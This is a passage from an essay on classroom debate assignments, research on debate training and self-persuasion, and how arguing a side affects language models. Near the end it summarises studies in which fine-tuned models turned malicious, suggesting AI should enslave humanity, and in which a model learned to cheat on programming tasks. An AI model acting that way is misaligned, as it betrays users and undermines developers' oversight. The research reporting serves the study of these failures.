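Three years later a teacher in Oswego County, New York, set a task that looks more like switch-side debate. High-school seniors in a programme run by a regional education centre had to imagine that they were Nazi officials and write a memo arguing for or against the Final Solution, the plan to murder the Jews of Europe. The instructions described this as an exercise in "going outside your comfort zone" and finding evidence for a point that a student might reject. Debate coaches give much the same reasons for having students argue either side of a topic such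 as the carbon tax.

Two students objected, and the teacher offered an alternative assignment. News reports focused on the instructions and the two objectors, so there is little public evidence of what the other students wrote. When reporters asked the state education commissioner, MaryEllen Elia, about the original assignment, she defended it as a way to get students thinking about both sides. A few days later, after her department looked into it, she said the teacher should not have given it and the school would not use it again. Officials said the teacher had apologised.

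Unlike the pupils in Rialto, these students were not expected to doubt that the Holocaust happened. According to the instructions, the exercise was not meant to create sympathy for the Nazis. Anyone who read the whole assignment would have understood that a memo in favour did not express its writer's own views, so writing one was not lying. The two students objected on other grounds.

The students had to find evidence for their assigned side, and it is hard to see what evidence a student could honestly offer for killing the Jews. An opponent of the carbon tax can cite household energy bills, but a student arguing for the Final Solution has only the Nazis' false claims about Jews, which she would have to restate in her own words and make sound as reasonable as possible. A Jewish classmate might have to listen to that argument or write it.

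Students do need to understand how educated officials talked themselves into genocide, and they can study the documents those officials left. The minutes of the Wannsee Conference, where senior officials coordinated the murders in January 1942, are short enough to read in a lesson. They contain no debate about whether to go ahead. Mass shootings had been under way for months, and the officials discussed matters such as who would count as a Jew. The assignment invented a "for" and an "against", which made the history look more like a policy debate than it was.

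### A controversy that biologists were not having

American opponents of evolution have made the same mistake on purpose. Courts had stopped public schools from teaching creationism as science, and around 2000 the Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle, began promoting a more modest demand, that schools "teach the controversy". The campaign wanted pupils to hear doubts about whether living things share ancestors, which biologists agreed they do. Biologists argue about other questions in evolution, such as how much genetic change comes from natural selection and how much from chance.

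In October 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, voted to make pupils aware of "gaps/problems" in Darwin's theory and of intelligent design, the view that some features of living things are best explained by a designer. The board wanted biology teachers to read ninth-graders a short statement saying that evolution was a theory and not a fact, and that a book called *Of Pandas and People* was available to anyone interested in the alternative. The teachers refused, so administrators read the statement instead and did not take questions.

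Eleven parents sued, and in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005) Judge John E. Jones III ruled for them after a six-week trial. He found that intelligent design was not science and that the board had acted to promote religion, which the Constitution forbids public schools to do. Drafts of the book presented as evidence showed that its editors had replaced references to creation with "intelligent design" about 150 times after the Supreme Court ruled against teaching "creation science" in 1987, while keeping essentially the same definition. Jones called the strategy of teaching the controversy, but not intelligent design itself, "at best disingenuous, and at worst a canard".

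The ruling does not outlaw debates on settled questions. Jones ruled against the policy because it promoted religion, and his decision bound only the parties, since a newly elected board chose not to appeal. The Discovery Institute had itself advised Dover to drop the policy because it did not want schools to require intelligent design.

But Jones's findings do explain how a school can mislead pupils without telling them that a false theory is true. If a school presents two positions as rivals, pupils will reasonably assume that experts take both seriously. In Dover, that assumption was false before anyone argued for either position. Experiments have since measured how this kind of false balance affects audiences.

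The trial was a much better debate than anything the board offered its pupils. The ninth-graders heard about a minute of one side's doubts and were given the name of a book. At the trial, expert witnesses for both sides testified at length, and lawyers who had spent months preparing cross-examined them. The judge could ask about anything he didn't follow.

### Why the assignments failed

Rialto and Dover's first mistake was to treat a settled question of fact as open. Oswego did the same with a settled moral question. A debater opposing a carbon tax can reason that somebody has to speak for the people who would lose from it, but nobody is entitled to have someone argue for genocide on their behalf.

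Source material made the damage worse in Rialto and could have done so in Dover. A false handout from a school is more dangerous than the same page found online, because pupils expect their teachers to have checked it. This is also why "let them reach their own conclusions" was such a poor defence. A historian can see what is wrong with the hoax website because she knows which documents it leaves out, but a thirteen-year-old given three handouts has no sign that one is worthless except that the other two disagree with it. The Oswego students were older and knew enough to reject what they were writing, and two of them recognised the problem before the state's education commissioner did. Their case suggests that knowledge protects students from being fooled but does not make such an assignment morally acceptable.

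Three notorious cases can't show how often such assignments fail, because newspapers don't report the ones that go well, such as a class that defends a flat Earth for an afternoon and then takes the arguments apart. None of the schools tested pupils' beliefs before and after the assignment or gave a similar class a different task for comparison. The assignments also had several faults at once, so it is unclear whether better sources, or an opponent to answer the hoax website, would have been enough to prevent the problems at Rialto.

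They do suggest how a school could teach the same skills with less risk. In 2000 the writer David Irving lost a libel case in London against the historian Deborah Lipstadt, who had called him a Holocaust denier. The historian Richard Evans had checked Irving's footnotes against the original documents and found that he had repeatedly misquoted and mistranslated them in ways that favoured Hitler. A teacher could give a class a few of those passages with the originals beside them and ask what had changed. The pupils would do what a debate judge does when someone alleges distortion, and none of them would have to argue that the Holocaust was a hoax.

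## Studies of whether debate training improves thinking

Unlike the schools in Rialto, Oswego County and Dover, researchers who study competitive debate have tried to measure its effect on students' thinking. They often use the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, a multiple-choice test in which students read short passages and decide, for instance, whether a conclusion follows or whether an argument is strong. A 1999 meta-analysis by Allen, Berkowitz, Hunt and Louden statistically pooled earlier studies of whether training in communication improves critical thinking. It covered several ways of teaching public communication, including forensics, the American name for competitive speech and debate.

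The correlation between training and critical thinking was 0.18 in studies that followed students over time and 0.20 in studies that compared different students at one point in time. These correlations convert to an effect size of about 0.4, which would put the average trained student ahead of roughly 65 percent of untrained ones. An effect size expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, so that results from different tests can be compared.

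Allen and colleagues also described the result as a 44 percent increase in critical thinking ability. The figure comes from a convention that converts a correlation into two success rates on either side of 50 percent. A correlation of 0.18 becomes 41 percent without training and 59 percent with it. The 44 percent is the relative difference between those two rates, not a rise in test scores.

Forensics had the largest effect of any training examined. But the other kinds also worked, including public speaking courses, which don't require students to switch sides. Teaching critical thinking by other methods also raises scores, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. Debate may therefore be one of several good ways to get students thinking.

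### A gap without any training

Debaters could outscore other students even if debate taught them nothing. In a school of 400 students, suppose half are keen readers, who average 70 on a reasoning test, and the other half average 50. If the debate team attracts mostly keen readers, its members would probably outscore the other students before any training.

| | Join the team | Stay out | Average score |
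|---|---|---|---|
| Keen readers | 80 | 120 | 70 |
| Other students | 20 | 180 | 50 |

The 100 debaters average 66, because 80 of them average 70 and 20 average 50. The 300 students who didn't join average 58. The debaters are 8 points ahead, but no student's score would be different if the school had never had a team. The whole gap comes from self-selection, meaning that students chose whether to join.

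A simple comparison of debaters with other students would count those 8 points as a benefit of debate. Testing the same debaters before and after avoids this mistake, since a keen reader would score 70 both times, but scores can also rise because students get older, take other classes and get used to the test. Walker and Kettler (2020), in *Developing Critical Thinking Skills in High Ability Adolescents*, report a gain of 0.40 standard deviations on the Cornell Critical Thinking Test after a course in debate and argument analysis. That is close to the pooled result from 1999, but they had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the gain the students would have made without the course.

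If a researcher knew which students were keen readers, she could compare the debaters among them with the non-debaters, and both groups would average 70. Schools don't record keenness, though, so she has to use substitutes such as earlier marks. Assigning students to debate by coin toss would work better. Each group would then contain about 100 keen readers and average about 60, so a large gap at the end of the year would probably be due to debate. But it is hard to make 200 randomly chosen teenagers give up their weekends for a debate team.

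### Chicago and Boston

The best-known evidence about school debate comes from the Chicago Debate League, which takes any student who wants to join and has its members practise three to five hours a week. Mezuk (2009), in *Urban Debate and High School Educational Outcomes for African American Males*, found that debaters were 70 percent more likely to graduate. They also had higher grades and were better prepared for college in English and reading, according to Education Week (2009).

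Anderson and Mezuk (2012), in *Participating in a Policy Debate Program and Academic Achievement Among At-risk Adolescents*, then studied students of all backgrounds over nearly the same years. They used the same league's records as the first study, so their results are only partly an independent check on it. They compared 2,449 students who had entered at least one tournament with 9,730 students chosen at random from the same schools and years. On the ACT, a college admissions test with a top score of 36, the debaters scored 1.57 points higher in reading and 1.42 points higher in English.

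The debaters were also "3.1 times more likely" to graduate, but this figure is a ratio of odds, not of graduation rates. If 75 percent of the other students graduated, odds 3.1 times as high would mean that about 90 percent of the debaters did.

The debaters in Anderson and Mezuk's study differed from the other students from the start. More of them were girls, and they were at lower risk of dropping out, judging by their eighth-grade achievement, poverty and special education. The analysis adjusted for these differences, so it compared debaters with students who had similar school records, but those records would not show which students were determined to go to college. The debaters were also 0.55 points ahead in maths, which debate gives little practice in, so part of their lead probably came from who joined. Alternatively, students who enjoyed debate may have started working harder at everything.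 Students who debated more had higher scores, but the keenest students are also the most likely to stay in debate.

CrimeSolutions' *Urban Debate League*, a United States government assessment, rates the programme "Promising" based on the 2012 study. The reviewers excluded another Chicago study by Mezuk and colleagues, from 2011, because it did not meet their criteria.

Schueler and Larned dealt with self-selection better in *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-going*. They studied 3,515 Boston public school students who had debated at some point over ten years, and compared each student's test scores in debate years with the same student's scores in other years. A keen reader from the imaginary school would score 70 in both kinds of year, so she could not create a false gain. The method would still overstate the effect of debate if a student became a keen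 reader at fifteen and joined the team for that reason, because her better reading would raise her scores in the debate years.

Reading scores were 0.13 standard deviations higher in years when students debated, enough to move an average student to about the 55th percentile. Schueler and Larned equate this with 68 percent of a year's learning in ninth grade, which sounds larger because ninth-graders improve by only about 0.19 standard deviations in a year. Maths scores hardly changed. This is good evidence that the reading gains didn't come from students tending to join debate in years when everything at school was going well, since their maths should then have improved too. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that students joined when they became more interested in reading.

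Education Next's *Resolved*, the researchers' own account for general readers, reports that students who had been the weakest readers in elementary school gained 0.24 standard deviations, against 0.10 for the strongest. Debaters also improved more on questions about a passage's main idea or the evidence for a claim (0.10) than on grammar, vocabulary and punctuation (0.06). Schueler and Larned treat this as a sign of critical thinking, which is a reasonable guess. But a student can find the evidence a passage gives for a claim without being able to tell whether the claim is true, and the researchers themselves ask for better measures.

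Schueler and Larned could not compare students with themselves on college entry, since a student leaves school only once. They instead compared debaters with similar students at schools that had no team, and found that 53 percent of debaters entered college within two years of their expected graduation, against 41 percent of the others. Self-selection can bias this comparison too. A school like the imaginary one but without a team would average 60, still 6 points behind the debaters, because its average mixes students who would have joined a team with those who would not. Matching students on background narrows such a gap but may not close it, and Schueler and Larned say they cannot rule out that selection explains some or all of the college result.

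More recent work has not supplied the missing random assignment. Carvalho and Queiroz e Melo (2026), in *Benefits of Student Debate in Upper Secondary Education*, searched eleven databases for peer-reviewed research from 1999 to 2023 and included 56 studies. Twenty-two were qualitative, such as interviews and case studies, and eight were theoretical. Six were quasi-experiments, which typically lack full random assignment, and the review has no category for randomised trials. It cites only five studies for gains in critical thinking, one of which is the 1999 meta-analysis. Carvalho and Queiroz e Melo conclude that the research strengthens the case for debate, but for critical thinking, at least, that conclusion seems stronger than the evidence supports.

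### Arguing against one's own view

Teachers can randomly assign sides in a class debate more easily than they can randomly assign students to a debate team. In a study published in 1999, Budesheim and Lundquist randomly assigned students in three college courses to argue either for or against the view they already held. The study tested for biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence for one's own view and find fault with the rest, so that a person who reads mixed evidence ends up more convinced than before. Students who defended their own view showed this bias, and arguing against their own view reduced it.

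This supports the debate coaches on an important point, since the student who favours a carbon tax may weigh the evidence more evenly if she has to oppose the tax than if she defends it.

However, a student who is less attached to her old opinion may have become attached to a new one. Lilly (2012), in *Assigned Positions for In-Class Debates Influence Student Opinions*, polled environmental science students on six questions, including carbon trading and nuclear power, and polled them again a week after a class debate on one of those questions. She had every student research both sides and write rebuttals for both, and told them not to look for a winner. Of the 90 students with complete records, 41 percent agreed with their side before it was assigned, and 77 percent agreed with it after the debate.

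The students mostly moved towards whichever side they had argued. If the better case had persuaded them, students on both sides of a question would have moved in the same direction. Lilly found this troubling and suggested telling students their side only when the class begins, or having them argue both sides. The shift she saw is an example of self-persuasion, which other experimenters have studied more closely.

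Faculty Focus, a website for college teachers, describes a class of about two dozen students in which those who had to argue against their own view changed their opinions more than the others did. That is not very surprising, because a student who already agrees with her assigned side has less room to move towards it.

The most careful recent experiment is by Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*. They had 203 students argue about contested issues such as abortion law, and randomly assigned each one to argue their own side or the opposite one. 153 students debated a partner in an anonymous online chat, and 50 only wrote a statement. Students tried to convince judges both that they really held the position and that they had the better argument.

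Debaters who argued against their own view moved 0.61 points on a five-point scale, towards either the opposing view or the middle. Those who argued for their own view moved 0.18 points in the same direction. About two weeks later, the gap between the groups had shrunk to 0.21 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Gamba and colleagues also asked how warmly the students felt towards someone who disagreed with them. Students who debated the opposite side felt warmer than before, and still did two weeks later. But the experiment did not show that they warmed more than students who debated their own side, so the conversation with an opponent may have mattered more than the assigned side. The comparison between debating and writing is weaker still, because students were not randomly assigned to debate or write, and the writing sessions took place later, just after the 2024 presidential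 election.

### Which part of debate does the work

A season of debate combines research, rebuttal, coaching, public speaking, competition and switching sides. A Boston student's reading could improve because of any of these, or because she spends her weekends on college campuses with people who expect to go to college.

The research debaters do is the explanation that best fits the Boston results. Policy debaters read a lot of difficult non-fiction and have to make sense of unfamiliar texts that their opponents produce mid-round, and the gains were in reading. Public speaking seems to help too, since Allen and colleagues found gains from every kind of communication training. The effect of coaching is harder to isolate. A teacher who spends several afternoons a week on the school newspaper might help students just as much, and Schueler and Larned want researchers to compare debate with other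 activities for this sort of reason.

Answering objections may improve thinking by itself, even when students have to invent the person objecting. PsyPost's *Imagining dialogue can boost critical thinking, study finds* describes an experiment in which Zavala and Kuhn had some students write an imaginary dialogue between people who disagreed and others write an essay. The students who wrote dialogues covered more of the topic and thought about it more critically. They had no coach, audience or prize, and the task took them an hour at most.

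Some teachers use argument without competition. Annenberg Learner describes one such method, structured academic controversy, in which students prepare a position, defend it, swap sides and then agree on a conclusion. In one comparison, students taught this way reconsidered their positions more than students who debated, and those who debated did so more than students who worked alone. But the method adds cooperation as well as swapping sides, so it is unclear which made the difference. It also does not always help. In *Effects of controversy on learning in cooperative groups*, a study of 36 engineering students, Smith, Johnson and Johnson found that students taught this way did about as well on tests of what they had learned as students in groups that aimed for agreement.

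*Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* reports three experiments with 2,734 people in which participants had to come up with arguments against their own view. They became less open to the opposing view if they also had to imagine being someone who held it.

None of these researchers isolated the effect of switching sides. Budesheim and Lundquist came close, as did Gamba and colleagues, but they varied which side a student argued, and each student argued only one. A tournament debater argues both, and coaches expect the second speech to weaken any attachment she formed to her side during the first.

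A league could test this by giving all its teams the same topic, coaching and number of rounds, and randomly assigning half of them to stay on one side all season. Everyone would take a reasoning test at the beginning and the end. Greene and Hicks describe tournaments that already had the right format, because a college could bring separate pairs for each side. Classroom experiments can also be large. *Perspective taking through model building* reports one with 1,479 students at two universities, in which the treatment group did three assignments on opposing views without debating anyone.

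### When the assigned side is false

These studies do not test settled falsehoods either. Policy debaters like those in Boston spend a year on a topic such as arms sales or immigration. Lilly deliberately chose questions with no clear right answer, and Gamba and colleagues chose policies on which people disagree.

The choice of topic affects what counts as a good result. Gamba and colleagues score a move towards the other side, or towards the middle, as an improvement. This is sensible for abortion law, but if the topic were whether vaccines cause autism, a student who went from being sure they don't to being unsure would also be scored as improving. In Lilly's class, 60 percent of the students who had disagreed with their assigned side came to agree with it. Perhaps far fewer would come to agree that vaccines cause autism, since the evidence against it is so strong, but a teacher would want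 none of them to.

Even biased assimilation is not always a fault. A student can reasonably distrust a small study linking vaccines to autism because she knows about much larger ones that found no link. In Zavala and Kuhn's study, some of the essay writers treated knowledge as a body of certain facts that exist apart from human judgment, and none of the dialogue writers did. Students should learn that knowledge involves judgment, but they also need to learn that some judgments have far more evidence behind them than others.

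Practice in speaking would presumably help a student whether or not her speech was true. The benefit of practice in research is less certain. A student who has to find the best case for the vaccine claim might learn a great deal from discovering how bad the sources are, especially if a coach or an opponent makes her face it, but she might also learn to make bad sources sound respectable. According to AERA's *Study*, Schueler and Larned include whether debate helps students distinguish fact from opinion among the questions that still need testing.

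The Chicago and Boston results come from students who made their own arguments. They give no reason to expect that asking an assistant for the vaccine essay will improve someone's thinking, unless she then does some of the work herself.

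## Experiments on what arguing a side does to the arguer

Experiments since the 1950s have repeatedly found that people who argue for a position come to believe it a little more. This is a different danger from the one that worried Theodore Roosevelt, who thought students who argue for anything would end up without convictions.

In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King published an early experiment in which students gave short talks from an outline while other students listened. The talks argued for forecasts, such as how many cinemas would survive competition from television. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the talk's conclusion than the listeners did. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) summarises this study and its 1956 sequel as showing that people who had to improvise a speech changed their opinions more than people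 who heard one or who read a prepared speech aloud and concentrated on delivery. Janis and King thought that the improvisers had persuaded themselves by rehearsing the case and inventing new arguments for it.

### Paid to call a dull task fun

Leon Festinger had another explanation. In his theory of cognitive dissonance, people find it unpleasant to hold two conflicting thoughts, such as "I believe X" and "I have just told someone the opposite". They can't take back what they said, so they may change what they believe. A good reason for having said it makes the conflict less unpleasant. Festinger and Carlsmith write the total dissonance as a function of D/(D + C), where D stands for the thoughts that conflict with the statement and C for those that justify it. Suppose D is 4. If a small reward makes C equal to 1, the ratio is 4/5, and if a large reward makes C equal to 12, the ratio is 1/4.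 The theory therefore predicts, oddly, that people will change their minds more when they are paid less.

To test it, Festinger and Carlsmith had Stanford students spend an hour putting spools on a tray and turning pegs. They then hired some of them, for $1 or $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. An interviewer later asked the students how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who hadn't told the lie, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1. Recordings showed that the $1 group had not argued any harder than the $20 group, so Janis and King's explanation did not seem to cover this result.

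If Festinger was right, arguing an assigned side should change debaters' own views fairly little. A student who opposes the carbon tax because her tournament told her to has a strong reason to say what she says. She also deceives nobody, whereas the students at Stanford were lying to a woman who appeared to believe them. Later experimenters varied how free people felt to refuse, instead of how much they were paid, and reported the same pattern. People who felt free to refuse to write an essay against their own view changed their minds more than people who were simply told to write it.

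*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) did not find that pattern among 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the laboratories asked students to write arguments for raising their own tuition fees. Students reminded that they could refuse became 1.00 point more favourable to the increase on a nine-point scale, and students simply told to write became 0.97 points more favourable. A third group, who wrote about other policies, became 0.47 points more favourable. Arguing for higher fees therefore added about half a point, and the reminder that they could refuse added almost nothing.

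Being told to argue a side does not seem to stop people's views from shifting toward that side. The shift was small, though, with the students moving from about 1.6 to about 2.6 on the scale and remaining firmly against paying more. Discomfort doesn't seem to be the cause, since the students who felt most uncomfortable while writing ended up less favourable than the rest. Vaidis and colleagues still think the inconsistency between the students' views and what they wrote may have mattered, but they can't rule out the simpler explanation that the students found their own arguments persuasive, which is roughly what Janis and King proposed in 1954.

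### Four debating tournaments

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied debaters at real tournaments, unlike the experiments above, in which nobody was a debater and the task was five minutes of typing. It surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person in 2019 and two online during the pandemic. Debaters learned the motion and their randomly assigned side, prepared for 15 minutes, filled in a survey, debated for about an hour and filled in another survey before they heard the result.

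A tournament suits this experiment well because debaters know that their sides are drawn at random, so the draw is no evidence of which side is right. When a psychologist asks someone to defend a claim, that person might suspect that the claim is true and shift for that reason. With debaters, any difference between the two sides must come from having the side and preparing to argue for it.

The surveys measured three things. The first was belief in facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, debaters estimated the chance that more than 35 percent of British respondents in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen area. The second was how strong debaters thought the case was. To measure this without asking them to rate themselves, the surveys had them estimate the chance that the teams proposing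 the motion would win most of the debates in the other rooms. Accurate estimates improved their chance of a cash prize. The third was how they divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one that favoured one side of the motion.

The table gives the gap between debaters who proposed a motion and debaters who opposed it.

| Measure | Gap just before the debate | Gap just after |
|---|---|---|
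| Chance that facts helpful to the proposers are true | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 points |
| Chance that proposers win most of the other debates (online tournaments only) | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donation to the charity on the proposers' side, in nine steps | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

If the opposing debaters thought a claim that favored the proposing side was 50 percent likely to be true, the proposing debaters thought it was about 57 percent likely. Each side accounts for about half of that gap, so an individual debater moved by only a few points. Before the debate, the effect on donations was too small to distinguish from chance, but it was clearer afterwards. On average, the effects were about a fifth as large as those found in laboratory studies.

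An hour of listening to the other side did not undo the shift. The gap on facts narrowed slightly and the other two widened slightly, but all these changes could be due to chance. The study was large enough that a halving of the gap on facts would probably have shown up. The debaters had been paying attention, since in the online tournaments the number of arguments they could think of for their opponents rose from 2.8 to 3.5.

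The debates did reduce a different kind of disagreement. Before speaking, debaters were more inclined to believe facts that suited their own politics, by 4.6 points, and afterwards the difference was 1.4 points. Schwardmann and colleagues point out that many debaters had just argued against their own political leanings, so the debate had not reinforced those leanings. This result supports the coaches' side of the dispute. A student who arrives at a tournament as a strong supporter of the carbon tax may leave less committed to it, although she may also have picked up a mild bias from her last speech.

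The bias lasted at least until the second day of the online tournaments, when the researchers asked the factual questions again. The gap was still about 80 percent as large as right after the debates, even though everyone had argued at least one other motion in between. The researchers could not contact the debaters after that.

The gap on the facts was about 10 points among debaters with less experience than average and about 4 among those with more, though people who are good at keeping a clear head may simply be the ones who stay in debating. Experience did not help debaters judge which side had the stronger case. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. Debaters evidently know about the bias but show it anyway. The judges at the online tournaments, most of them experienced debaters, predicted a gap of 10.5 points on the facts, and the actual gap was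 7.8.

One cause is how debaters prepare. In their 15 minutes, they thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and then didn't account for having searched harder on that side. This lopsided preparation explained 44 percent of the shift in confidence but only 14 percent of the shift in factual beliefs, so something else must have made debaters think that a survey result that helped their side was more likely to be real.

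### Taking a side without arguing for it

People's beliefs may start to shift as soon as they want a side to win. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, tested this in ten experiments with 3,104 people, most of whom never had to construct an argument. In the first, participants read a story about Harrison, a finance executive on trial for embezzlement, which stated whether he was guilty. They were then randomly assigned to be his defence lawyer or his prosecutor in a game where "disproving evidence" meant pressing the space bar when the word "guilty" or "innocent" appeared under his photograph.

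Participants also read about five good deeds and five bad deeds from Harrison's past, and decided which reflected his true self. On average, defenders chose 3.7 of the good deeds and 1.9 of the bad ones, while prosecutors chose 2.4 of the good and 3.4 of the bad. Both groups had the same information about him, and the prospect of a $10 bonus for fast reactions was enough to lower the prosecutors' opinion of his character.

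The last two experiments used professional lawyers, who learn in training that they can represent a client and still judge the case objectively. Each lawyer imagined working either for a chemical company or for the former employee it was suing over trade secrets. Their judgments favored their imaginary client too, even when a correct guess about whether the man had stolen the secrets could win them $200. The first of these two experiments is a little less convincing than it sounds, because it motivated the lawyers by having them write about how fulfilling it would be to represent the client, which is already a mild form of self-persuasion.

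Warning people about this bias does little to prevent it. In one of their experiments, Melnikoff and Strohminger told people that their role might bias them and that they had to avoid this. They conclude from the whole series that people cannot control the effect. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (2020), Spamann randomly assigned law students to one side of a classroom case and asked them to predict the outcome. Within 40 minutes, their predictions favoured their own side. Reminding them that prediction requires more neutrality than advocacy made no difference.

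So Murphy's critics worried too little about the effect on the student. They showed that a debate judge would not mistake an assigned speech for the student's opinion, but the student herself may start to confuse the two.

### Why thinking of the other side can also reduce bias

Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. In one experiment from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), participants read new evidence on a social issue about which they already had opinions. The researchers asked some of them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider the opposite by checking whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had favoured the other side. In a second experiment, participants tested a first impression of somebody's personality. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to be fair did. This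 strategy also worked when the materials merely made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

This fits with the failure of Spamann's reminder. A person who sets out to be fair usually feels she already is. Asking her what she would think of the same study with the result reversed gives her a specific task.

The findings are compatible if people judge a question partly by the reasons that come to mind and forget how those reasons got there. Suppose the student who favours a carbon tax can think of six reasons for it and one against. Preparing to oppose it gives her four more reasons against, and six to five is a fairer picture of the debate than six to one. Her teammate has never thought about the tax and starts with one reason on each side. The same preparation leaves him with one reason for and five against, which gives him a new bias. Whether the assignment helped depended on where each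 student started. This explains how Budesheim and Lundquist could find that students weighed evidence more evenly after arguing against their own view, while debaters at tournaments became less even-handed on motions they had first heard 15 minutes earlier.

Lord's participants also had no opponent to beat, whereas a debater thinks about the other side mainly to find out how to answer it. This may be why the tournament debaters could learn several new arguments for the opposing side without moving towards that side.

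Switching sides should help the teammate, since a speech in favour of the tax would make him look for the reasons he had skipped. The tournament experiments could not test this, because every round had a new motion and nobody argued both sides of the same one. American policy debaters do argue both sides of the same motion, often several times in a weekend. They probably end up with a better balance of reasons than someone who has spoken only once, but they may lean towards whichever side they argued last or whichever side won. To be safe, a coach could borrow the method of Lord and colleagues and finish by asking each student which piece of her own evidence she would have rejected if her opponents had read it out.

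Balance is still not a good outcome on a settled question. A student's only reason to think that vaccines don't cause autism may be that large studies found no link. After an afternoon preparing to argue that they do, she will have six bad reasons to believe it. If she judges by how many arguments she remembers, she will be worse off than when she started, and switching sides would only partly undo that.

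The tournament results can't show how far such a student would move. The organisers chose balanced motions, and the factual questions were mostly about figures that hardly anyone knows by heart, which made wishful thinking easy. A nurse who knows the vaccine research well would presumably move much less than the debaters did, but a fourteen-year-old hearing about it for the first time might not.

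### When the arguer is a language model

An AI assistant that writes the vaccine essay composes the arguments itself, which Janis and King thought was responsible for the shift. A comparable effect on the assistant could take two forms. The essay might affect what the model writes later in the same conversation, or producing such essays might change the model itself. The second can happen only through training, the process in which developers adjust the numbers, called weights, that determine the model's responses.

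*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether arguing a side changes the views expressed by GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers asked it to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then to rate him. It rated his overall leadership 1.5 points higher after a positive essay than after a negative one (Harvard Gazette, *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, 2025), although they had told it not to base its ratings on the essay (PsyPost, *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*). The ratings shifted more when the prompt gave the impression that the model could choose which essay to write than when it was assigned one. Lehr and colleagues took this as a sign of something that functions like a human self, but left open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

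A more ordinary explanation is that a language model produces each response from all the text in the conversation so far, which after a positive essay includes several paragraphs of praise for Putin. *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (Cummins et al., 2025) argues that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can have extreme effects on a model's responses, and that no sense of self is needed to explain these effects. Lehr and colleagues answer in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that they had only described the model as mimicking human dissonance, had never claimed that it was sentient, and had new data against the explanation from context.

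The effect of choice is the most interesting part of the result and the hardest to interpret. GPT-4o showed the effect that psychology textbooks describe in people, but Vaidis and colleagues could not find it in thousands of people. One possible reason is that GPT-4o's training text contained many descriptions of the classic experiments. It might also have treated an essay it had apparently chosen to write as better evidence of the views it was supposed to express.

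For someone using an assistant, it hardly matters who is right about the self. If a user requests an essay in praise of a politician and then asks in the same conversation what the politician was really like, the essay may influence the answer. The answer is supposed to be sincere, but the model generates it with the performative essay still in its context. The user can avoid this by asking in a new conversation, as long as the assistant doesn't carry over memories from old ones. A debater can't start afresh in this way, and the tournament debaters were still biased the next day.

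The Putin experiment tested one model, now old, on a matter of judgment, where a rating can shift by degrees. It does not show that GPT-4o would have started saying that vaccines cause autism after writing an essay arguing that they do. The correct answer to that question appears many times in a model's training data.

### What training on requested misbehaviour does

Evidence on the second question comes from computer code rather than essays. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. On a set of open-ended questions chosen to bring this out, about 20 percent of its answers were harmful or malicious, including some proposing that AI should enslave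 humanity. The original model gave no such answers.

For comparison, they trained another copy on the same insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing it for a computer security class. This copy learned to produce the same flawed programs, but it showed almost none of the wider misbehaviour on the open questions. The replies in the two sets of examples were identical, but those in the original set betrayed the user, who had not asked for insecure code.

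In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Daniel Tan and colleagues suggested that this works because training changes a model most where the example replies differ from what it would already predict. If an instruction in the prompt makes an odd feature of those replies predictable, training changes the model's general behaviour less. In one experiment, the assistant in the training examples always replied in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the statement that the assistant always speaks Spanish, the resulting model wrote in capitals but went back to English once the statement was removed. An instruction that called the assistant malicious similarly reduced the spread of misbehaviour from the insecure code. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic used the same method on a model that was learning to cheat on programming tasks. When the prompt described the cheating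 as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour that otherwise came with it disappeared.

This looks a lot like the distinction between performative and sincere assertion. When the request explains why the model produced the content, the content doesn't become a general trait of the model. A direct order did not protect people in this way in the tuition-fee experiment, where students ordered to write changed their minds as much as those who were free to refuse. The comparison is loose, because one experiment measured opinions about fees and the other measured whether a model turned malicious.

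Training a model on thousands of vaccine essays may not be safe, even if each essay comes with a request. A request changes whether writing insecure code is bad behaviour, but an essay also makes factual claims, and language models pick up claims from text that repeats them. The request may keep the model from becoming dishonest in general but still leave it a little more inclined to connect vaccines with autism. A developer could check by training two copies of the model on the same essays, one with the requests and one without, and then asking each in a fresh conversation whether vaccines cause autism.

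## What students learn when an assistant writes the argument

People who compose an argument tend to shift their views towards it. A student who has an assistant write her essay doesn't compose the argument herself, so she may avoid this bias, but she may also miss the benefits that coaches claim for arguing the other side.

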